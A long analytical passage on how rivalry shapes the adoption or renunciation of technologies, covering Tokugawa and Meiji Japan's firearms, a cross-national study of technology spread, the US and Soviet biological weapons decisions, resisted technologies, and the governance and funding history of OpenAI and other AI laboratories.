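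Sharman also thinks rulers could rarely tell what had won a war. A victory might be due to tactics, money, allies, disease or luck, and the next war might not come for years. Suppose the better of two ways of organising an army wins 60 per cent of the time. A ruler who watches five wars has about a one in three chance of seeing the worse one win most of them. Rulers might then copy an army for its prestige rather than its effectiveness.

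This objection is strong for tactics and organisation, but weaker for weapons, which people can examine and test without fighting a war. After the battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian gunfounders inspected captured Ottoman cannons and found the metal so poor that the guns had to be melted down with new metal added. In seventeenth-century China, Jesuit missionaries helped the emperors' craftsmen make better cannons, although the Jesuits knew about designing and testing them only from books. A sergeant on a practice ground could also notice the kind of improvement in firing rates that Hoffman describes.

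Sharman also argues that defeat seldom destroyed a state, so war could not reliably remove states with bad armies. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal reports that about half of the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, but that violent takeovers of whole states have been rare since 1945. She attributes this rarity largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States has upheld. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

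Fazal also found that the states most likely to die were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Poland was both a buffer state and badly defended, so its disappearance is not clear evidence that selection worked against weak armies. Since 1945, conquest has eliminated hardly any states, yet armies have changed their weapons enormously, so selection by elimination can't explain the spread of jet aircraft or guided missiles.

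### Ambition and threat

In early modern Europe, too, firearms spread largely because existing states adopted them. Around 1620 about 40 per cent of French infantrymen carried firearms and most of the others carried pikes. By 1700 all French infantrymen carried firearms. France existed throughout, so this change happened entirely within one state. Other European powers also gave up the pike within a few decades, too quickly for states with muskets to have conquered those without.

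It is harder to tell whether rulers adopted better weapons out of fear of defeat or hope of conquest. In Hoffman's account, kings mainly wanted glory and territory, and Louis XIV of France, who ruled the strongest state in Europe, fits that description well. But the Dutch Republic had no king, and merchants had a large part in governing it. While fighting Spain for independence in the 1590s, its army introduced Europe to volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns to shoot and reload. The threat of defeat was apparently enough to produce innovation in a state not seeking glory.

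European war therefore provides much better evidence that threatened states copied their rivals' guns than that states without guns were eliminated, though the ambition of kings also explains much of the spread. Selection helps explain why a few states became so large, but not why nearly all states ended up with the same guns. There is also no European evidence of what would have happened to a major power that gave up firearms, because none did, although Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came closer to doing so.

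## Japan's firearms and technology adoption under weaker or stronger rivalry

If competition between states drives the spread of technology, adoption should slow when rivalry eases and speed up when it returns. Japan is a better test of this than any European country, because it had a long civil war, then more than two centuries of peace, then a sudden threat from abroad. Dafoe cites Japan as a country sheltered enough to refuse a useful technology, though historians dispute how much it refused.

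### Guns in the civil wars

From the late fifteenth century, Japan's regional lords fought one another for land and control of the country. In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the southern island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets, which used a smouldering cord to light the powder, and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Within a few years, several towns on the main island were making muskets, and lords were ordering them by the hundred. About 30 per cent of the troops Japan sent to invade Korea in the 1590s used firearms.

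Dafoe's theory predicts this for rivals in close contact. Lords also risked elimination, since a defeated lord could lose his lands or his life. But by 1600 the leading lords on both sides had guns, so having them can't explain who won. Many popular accounts still treat gunpowder as the main cause of political change in this period. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Japan with Europe, attributes that view's appeal partly to its simplicity, since its critics favour several causes at once and haven't agreed on an alternative.

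### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi controlled all of Japan by 1590. Tokugawa Ieyasu took power after Hideyoshi's death, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603, and defeated his last serious enemies in 1615. Apart from a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan then had no major war until the 1860s. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki.

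Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case of Japan's firearms famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Later writers who relied on his book explained this by the warriors' attachment to the sword and their fear of armed commoners.

According to Enomoto (2018), *Giving Up the Gun?*, Japanese historians reject Perrin's account because local records contradict it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Shimabara rebellion, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

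Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, also found that guns were surprisingly common in villages, particularly in the countryside around Edo, now Tokyo. For most of the period, people thought of them as farm tools for scaring or killing animals that damaged crops. People began to see guns as weapons again only in the 1840s, when villagers and officials grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups. By one estimate, Japan had 150,000 to 200,000 guns during the Tokugawa period.

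The rules were also narrower than Perrin suggested. Hideyoshi's order of 1588 told peasants to surrender firearms along with other weapons, but Enomoto explains that in practice it mainly restricted who could carry swords, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. In 1610 the shogunate banned villagers from using guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, but it didn't ban them from owning guns.

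These findings refute the claim that Japan gave up guns, but its military technology did stagnate in peacetime, as Dafoe's theory predicts. Flintlocks had reached Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but Japanese armies kept the matchlock. European armies had largely replaced it by the early eighteenth century, and by Hoffman's figures, French infantry fired ten times as fast in 1750 as in 1600.

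Japanese gunmaking declined partly because of peace and partly because of government restrictions. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* notes that demand for weapons fell and that the shogunate harshly restricted unauthorised gunmaking while keeping its own arsenals. From 1607 it limited authorised production to one centre and required official approval for sales. It later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made any guns, to give them less reason to sell to anyone else.

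The timing suggests that these rules mattered at least as much as peace. In Sakai, another important gunmaking town, output was about 290 guns a year in the 1620s. It passed 2,000 in some years of the 1650s and 1660s, when the country had been at peace for decades and farmers and hunters were still allowed guns. By about 1700, after the authorities had tightened licensing, output had fallen to 500 a year or fewer.

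The shogunate both ended the rivalry among Japan's lords and restricted gunmaking, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. It restricted gunmaking to protect its own power, because it still feared the lords, some of whom had fought against it. Weak rivalry abroad made this safe, since no foreign enemy was likely to take advantage. A French king who had frozen his army's muskets at the level of 1600 would have been in great danger by 1700.

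In *No True Scotland*, an essay on which past societies count as evidence about technology, criticalmaas rejects as indefensible the usual grounds for excluding pre-industrial societies such as Japan in this period. Excluding them also risks making a theory impossible to refute, because any awkward case can be called irrelevant.

### Perry and the Meiji reforms

Japan's leaders recognised the danger from the West before it reached them. When Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842, the shogunate responded by trying to avoid conflict with Western powers. According to *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025), disagreement among the lords and a shortage of money prevented any substantial change in defence until 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports.

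Reform sped up in the 1860s. Satsuma and Choshu, two powerful domains in the south-west, learned about Western gunnery in battle. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and Choshu fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864. The shogunate began to form Western-style units, but when French instructors arrived they had only about 250 men to train. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, an alliance led by Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the shogunate in the name of the emperor.

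The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. It modelled its army on the French and its navy on the British, and copied Western postal systems, courts and police. Its leaders said openly that they wanted to be able to fight Western powers, and to persuade them to revise the unequal treaties Japan had signed under pressure. In 1887 Inoue Kaoru, one of these leaders, said Japan must "make the empire like the countries of Europe". Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

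Two decades after Perry arrived, a country that had kept the matchlock for three centuries was building a modern conscript army. This strongly supports the prediction that adoption speeds up when rivalry returns. Nearly all of this change was adaptation, because no foreign power conquered Japan. The shogunate and some 260 domains did disappear, but not because modern armies survived while old-fashioned ones died out. The shogunate had also been adopting Western methods, and the victors dissolved their own domains along with the rest.

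China faced a greater threat than Japan but reformed much more slowly, which fits the theory poorly. By 1860 it had lost two wars to Western powers. It had a long land border with Russia and later had the British and French empires to its south, whereas Japan was protected by the sea.

Haym and Motin explain the difference by what they call embeddedness. China had been the strongest state in Asia for centuries, so its rulers and officials trusted the practices that had apparently made it strong. Japan was used to being weaker than China and had less to unlearn. This is plausible, but Haym and Motin developed the idea to explain these two countries and haven't yet tested it on others. Even Japan took about twenty years after the First Opium War to begin serious reform. The comparison does show that a threat leads to reform only once the people in charge believe reform is needed, which can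 take decades.

### Measuring rivalry across the world

Perry's arrival changed the level of threat, but it also opened Japan to foreign trade, machines and teachers, any of which could have sped up adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for the same pattern in many countries. Helen Milner is a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad was a data journalist at The Economist. They wanted to know why, in some periods, many countries adopt many technologies unusually fast.

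A study of technology adoption covered twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It measured the yearly growth in each technology's use per person, such as kilometres of railway per person. It excluded a technology from the point when use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not count as a failure to adopt.

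To measure rivalry, they used an index of how unequally power is distributed among states. A state's power is its average share of the world total of six things: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If s is each state's share and n is the number of states, then:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Concentration would be 0 if four states had equal power, 0.2 if one had 40 per cent of the power and the others 20 per cent each, and 0.6 if one had 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. The real figure varied between 0.22 and 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat low concentration as a sign of strong rivalry, and they found that years of low concentration had more wars, more armed disputes and higher military spending.

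### Lobbying under outside threat

Their explanation starts from the fact that new technologies have enemies at home. Canal owners lose money when a railway opens, and they can offer a government money or political support to block it. In the model, established firms lobby against a new technology and consumers lobby for it. The government wants support from both, but it also wants to survive disputes with other states, and adopting the technology makes the country stronger. It chooses the level of support for the technology, t, that maximises:

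3V(t) + F(t) + C(t)

F is the technology's value to firms, which falls as t rises, and C is its value to consumers, which rises with t. V is the value of being in a stronger position in a dispute. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses.

V depends on how likely a dispute is and on how widely states differ in strength. A small improvement matters more among states of similar strength. Suppose a new railway would make a country one unit stronger. If its possible opponents range evenly from 10 units weaker to 10 units stronger, the railway lifts it past 5 per cent of them. If they range evenly from 2 units weaker to 2 stronger, it lifts the country past 25 per cent.

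Now suppose the railway would cost canal owners 10 and benefit its passengers by 6. A dispute is certain, and losing the dispute would cost each of the three parties 20. If the railway improves the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it is worth an extra 1 to each party, or 3 in all. The benefits come to 9, less than the cost of 10, so the government blocks it. If the railway improves the chance by 25 points, it is worth an extra 5 to each party. The benefits then come to 21, and the government backs it. The canal owners' net loss also falls from 9 to 5, so they will pay less to stop the railway.

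The model fits Japan less well than one might expect. In 1853 Japan was so much weaker than the Western powers that a small improvement would not have changed the outcome of a dispute, and in the model a government in that position has little reason to make one. But Japan's leaders hoped to catch up over decades, which the model leaves out because it has only a single round of decisions.

### What the data show

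Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with use growing by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. Over twenty years, use per head would triple at the faster rate and rise to about 2.3 times its starting level at the slower one. The difference in growth rates was larger than the one associated with a comparable change in democracy, war or civil war.

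Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. That makes it less likely that new technology was simply redistributing power. The result also held when Milner and Solstad left steel and energy out of the index, and when they left out each country's own power.

The main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, but the evidence is thinner than that number suggests because concentration has only one value a year, which every country shares. The analysis also calculates its margin of error as if each technology in each country were separate evidence. A worldwide slump affects adoption everywhere at once, so the result probably looks too precise. Milner and Solstad also ran a test on yearly world averages, which avoids this problem but has only 188 observations, and one year is usually much like the next. When they allowed for the worldwide spread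 of democracy in that test, the estimated effect of concentration shrank by about a third. There is only one world history to test, and other slow trends could have a similar influence on the estimate.

Something other than fear of falling behind could also produce this pattern. When a few states hold most of the power, Milner and Solstad note, they can more easily agree to withhold technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. When power is spread out, there are more sellers and more eager buyers. They think this matters mainly for the most advanced and most military technologies. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect grew by about 20 per cent. That result favours fear of falling behind as the explanation, but it rests on removing only two technologies.

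The study is also about adoption rather than invention. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so adoption accounts for much of the world's technological change, but it depends on earlier invention. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the dates at which the twenty technologies were invented. Their results therefore support the view that rivalry affects how fast existing technologies spread, but provide little evidence on whether it determines which technologies exist.

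### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad also describe a case in which politicians stated their reasons. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts in the 1840s had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. An earlier public investment, the Göta Canal, had also been expensive and unprofitable.

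The Crimean War, in which Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia, broke out in October 1853. Sweden's parliament met in late November and soon decided to invest heavily in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. The government put a colonel in charge of building the main lines and told him to take account of defence. In the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

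People had known for about two decades that trains could carry troops, but defence had come to seem more urgent. Still, once a war began, people whose scheme parliament had turned down for a generation had an obvious reason to present it as a matter of national security.

The case also fits the general theory less closely than it first appears. World concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. On Milner and Solstad's estimate, that would raise adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, far too little to explain why a country with no railways decided to build a national network. The Swedes were reacting to a war involving Russia, their powerful neighbour, rather than to a gradual change in the world distribution of power.

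### Incentives rather than elimination

In Milner and Solstad's model, no state dies. Governments support a technology because they foresee a loss if they don't, so the model is about incentives. The evidence from Sweden and Japan also concerns incentives. Sweden changed its policy within months of the outbreak of a war it was not fighting in, and Meiji Japan rebuilt its army without having been conquered. These changes, like European armies giving up the pike, happened too quickly for the death of states to explain them.

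This is consistent with Waltz, who expected competition to work mostly through imitation, but it changes what we can predict from his theory. If technology spread only because states without it did not survive, leaders' opinions would hardly matter in the long run. But when states adapt in anticipation of a threat, the pressure to adapt is only as strong as their leaders believe the threat to be. Qing officials who trusted their old institutions felt little pressure for decades, even though the danger was real.

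## Biological weapons, given up by one rival and expanded by another

In November 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, and at about the same time the Soviet Union decided to develop far more advanced ones. Each country saw the other as its main enemy, had a large nuclear arsenal and had worked on biological weapons for more than 25 years. If competition leaves states little choice about military technology, the two should have made the same decision. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in the middle of the Cold War, whereas the Tokugawa shoguns had no foreign enemy to fear when they restricted gunmaking.

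### Why the United States stopped

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons soon after taking office in 1969. These weapons had become a political embarrassment because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah the year before, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

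The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the US Department of State, required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. The United States kept its chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. It didn't need germ weapons for either purpose. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying in private that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

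Giving up biological weapons could even help the United States compete. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that these weapons might give poor countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, so it had little to gain from showing others that a cheaper substitute worked.

*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had finally brought technical success. He doubted whether the country would ever need the weapons.

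The November decision left open the question of toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon renounced those too in February 1970, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits Meselson with that step. Interviewers tend to overstate their guests' influence, but this claim concerns only one part of the policy, which one well-connected scientist could plausibly have settled.

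### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted it to cover chemical weapons too. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the American renunciation helped to change their minds. Milton Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Soviet change of position to 1971, after which the two superpowers negotiated the final wording.

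Countries began signing the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons* in April 1972. Its members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so vaccine research remains legal. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states.

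The convention has no system for checking whether members obey it. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes legal duties, political commitments and voluntary measures that encourage compliance, but identifies verification as still missing. Negotiators spent several years trying to add a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

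### Why the Soviet Union went the other way

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and by the late 1960s it had stagnated. Some defence ministry officials thought that it wasn't solving any problems and that the country's growing nuclear strength made it unnecessary. Nixon reasoned similarly, but the Soviet officials who held this view lost the argument.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the result largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he wanted money to help it catch up. Several former weapons scientists said he had no personal interest in weapons but knew what the leadership would pay for. He supposedly remarked that nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll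 get full support". His ally Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, wanted to preserve and expand it.

Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could argue that the United States was about to turn the new science of genetic engineering into weapons. A suspicious official could discount Nixon's announcement by supposing that the work had moved to universities and private companies. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects.

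Some of the misunderstanding was probably honest. In 1970 an American army journal published an article speculating about future biological weapons. A Soviet military journal was very unlikely to print such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the American article had been approved too.

American intelligence may have contributed to the Soviet expansion. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, a 2012 report in the Bangor Daily News, describes a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that American operatives had spread false stories that a secret US programme continued after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of at least one weapon because they believed these stories.

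The Soviet leadership approved the new programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, then signed the convention in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. Western governments knew little about it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention, but Russia denied this again after Vladimir Putin took power.

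The official records are still secret. Zilinskas relied mainly on scientists who had worked in the civilian part of the programme and had no access to decisions at the top, so his account of why the leaders agreed is partly inference.

### What explains the difference

Low military value explains why Nixon could end the American programme without much risk. It explains the difference between the two countries only if the weapons were worth more to Moscow. They may have been, since the Soviet General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic forces, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops along a very long border in 1969. But the scientists who told Zilinskas how the weapons might have been used were guessing, because none of them had seen the war plans.

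Fear of being outcompeted fits the Soviet decision much better than the American one. Nixon promised to destroy the American stockpile whether or not other countries agreed to destroy theirs. Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they feared falling behind the American one, which had closed. The Cold War made the threat believable, and people who wanted money for laboratories or a larger command had an incentive to exaggerate it.

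The convention can't have caused the American renunciation, which came more than two years earlier, and it did not stop the Soviet programme. It did force the Soviet Union to keep its weapons secret, which made them useless as a deterrent. In 1984 Ronald Reagan's government, which was greatly increasing military spending, formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme, but it did not restart the American one. The convention may have helped to hold the United States to its decision, though the low military value of biological weapons would explain this just as well.

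The choices of a few people seem to explain most of why the two countries' policies diverged when they did. Lyndon Johnson had kept the American programme going, and another president in Nixon's place might have done the same. But later changes of leader reversed neither decision. Nixon's successors upheld his renunciation, and when Yeltsin ordered the Russian programme to close, the defence ministry secretly kept its biological institutes running.

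### Whether the United States lost anything

The United States doesn't seem to have lost anything by giving up biological weapons. The Soviet Union never attacked it with them and broke up in 1991 for reasons that had little to do with them. The United States also kept its lead in biology, which came mostly from civilian research. The Soviet programme used up money and scientists' time, and in 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

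That doesn't prove stopping was safe. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack, and stopping may have been a foolish risk even though none came.

Selection, however, depends on what happens to the states. Giving up biological weapons did not noticeably help or harm the United States, so selection had no difference in outcome to act on. A great power in a dangerous rivalry had enough slack to give up an entire class of weapon, at least while it had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

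### Other technologies that people resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases of similar restraint, in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes biological weapons only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

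In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have made Covid vaccines available over a month earlier, which would have prevented many thousands of deaths and saved the economy billions or even trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Research ethics boards have an incentive to be cautious, since people will blame them if a volunteer dies but won't thank them for lives saved by a faster trial.

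Geoengineering could cool the planet, for example by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. For decades most researchers avoided the subject, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years, so individuals can have a large influence on a small field.

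In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace gives a longer list that includes human cloning and genetically modified crops, and concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". In some of her examples, nobody resisted the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. As Alchian said of methods in a market, a technology can't spread until somebody tries it, and a large reward doesn't guarantee that anybody will try soon.

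The main weakness of AI Impacts' cases, which it acknowledges, is that it is often unclear who would have gained. A country that cooled the planet would bear the whole cost and might gain no lead over its rivals, because they would benefit from the cooling too. Competition between states therefore gives it little reason to act. Similarly, Pfizer might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine a month sooner. These examples are good evidence that people forgo technologies that would benefit the world, but weaker evidence that they forgo technologies that would help them beat a competitor.

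### Whether restraint works only when it costs little

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, argues that people can restrain a technology only if they have a good substitute. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes this argument at length to oppose it. Mechanize says countries can restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price, but that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. The American renunciation fits this argument well, since Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept nuclear ones.

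Drago objects that nothing could refute Mechanize's claim, because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. One way to avoid this circularity is to ask what informed people thought a technology was worth before anyone decided whether to use it. By that standard, biological weapons are a disputed case, because officials in both countries disagreed about their value. Challenge trials had an uncertain benefit, and ordinary trials were an established substitute.

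Nuclear weapons, which Mechanize and Grace both mention, are the best test because their power was clear after 1945. Only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made. Mechanize is therefore wrong if it means that restraint always fails when the advantage is overwhelming.

But most countries that held back from nuclear weapons had some substitute or faced less danger. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and South Africa disarmed as the Cold War was ending. Ukraine is a more troubling example because it handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to fire the missiles, so it is hard to know whether keeping them would have protected it. The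 United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals and let each other's inspectors check, but neither gave up its weapons entirely.

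## AI laboratories with different founding aims and similar conduct

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the same contest and made opposite decisions about germ weapons. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, are the reverse case. They started with different aims, but most now train the same kind of general-purpose model, sell access to it and spend heavily on training the next one. Competition may have deprived laboratories that did otherwise of resources. Laboratory leaders may also have copied one another, or wanted much the same thing all along.

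### How OpenAI came to need investors

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It planned to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish.

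OpenAI's founders thought at first that progress depended more on good ideas from top researchers than on large computers. They changed their minds as the most impressive systems turned out to be those that used the most computing power. OpenAI (2024) says that donors gave it $137 million in cash, and that by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion.

No charity could easily raise that much, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called this "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

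The new company said it would concentrate on research rather than commercial products, and it did so for about a year. By 2020, according to OpenAI's own history, it could raise more capital only by showing that its technology could earn revenue, so it built its first product. It launched ChatGPT in 2022.

The earliest of these steps came from OpenAI's need for money rather than from rivals, since it had no customers to lose in 2019. It wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and doing so looked expensive. Its mission did not strictly require it to build AGI itself. Lawfare quotes Greg Brockman, one of the founders, saying in 2019 that the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". An organisation that didn't mind who built AGI could have remained a charity, as the Allen Institute for AI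 in Seattle did. The institute went on publishing respected research, but it didn't train models as capable as OpenAI's.

### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and noted that the independent directors, who were the majority, held no shares in the company. Formally, the arrangement worked as designed, since directors with nothing to gain from profits had used their power over the business.

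The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman failed in less than a week. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

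The staff had money at stake because they were selling shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the buyers had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) also reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter. Other investors were considering legal action, according to a second Fortune report (2023). But many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly and would not explain itself. The letter alone is not enough to tell these motives apart.

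A law firm's review concluded that Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development, although many people remember it as a fight between safety and profit. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI's summary of the review adds that the old board did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so some caution about the findings is reasonable.

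*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, relates the crisis to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that companies listed on a stock exchange tend to lose their social aims. If a bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting more, each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, since one person's shares will hardly affect the outcome. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the profitable policy before any bidder appears, an example of what is called anticipatory adaptation in firms and states.

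*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that by restraining ordinary shareholders, OpenAI left itself exposed to pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning irreplaceable employees and suppliers with a share in its future profits. Without OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft's computers, the board would have controlled very little. The change of leaders might have shown how much leaders' motives mattered, but the new leaders did not last long enough for anyone to see what they would have done differently.

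### What changed in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The new company would run the business, while the non-profit would hold shares and do charitable work. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but, with so much money involved, needed "conventional equity". Investors in its latest funding rounds could reportedly take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not loosen the non-profit's control by certain dates.

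Altman gave a further reason in a letter to staff in May 2025. He wrote that the cap on profits had made sense when it seemed one AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors. By then competition was shaping the company's legal form, because investors who disliked a cap could fund a laboratory without one.

However, investors did not get everything in the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI, and the non-profit stayed in control. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company made several changes because of those talks. When the restructuring finished in October 2025, the non-profit had a stake worth about $130 billion and Microsoft had 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted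 long-standing limits on raising capital.

OpenAI removed its profit cap because it needed capital, but charity law kept the non-profit in control. After the events of 2023, it is hard to judge how effective that control is. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, quotes California's attorney general promising to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI follows its charitable mission, which suggests that he did not think the new structure was enough to ensure it would.

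By June 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and had confidentially filed paperwork for a possible initial public offering. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, O'Brien (2026) reports an analyst's view that the company had few other sources for the capital it needed.

### Five laboratories compared

The other leading laboratories reached a similar position from different starting points.

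| Laboratory | Founded | Stated aim | Main early source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | To "solve intelligence" and use it to solve other problems | Venture capital, then Google from 2014 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | To benefit humanity, free of financial obligations | Donations, then Microsoft |
| Anthropic | 2021 | To develop advanced AI responsibly | Private investors, later Google and Amazon |
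| xAI | 2023 | To understand the universe | Elon Musk and private investors |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | To do basic research towards AGI | A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer |

DeepMind's founders sold it to Google partly to get access to more computing power. For years it was best known for programs that played games and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged it with another research group, and the combined laboratory's main project became Gemini, a family of general models much like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind still does a lot of scientific work but is no longer known mainly for it.

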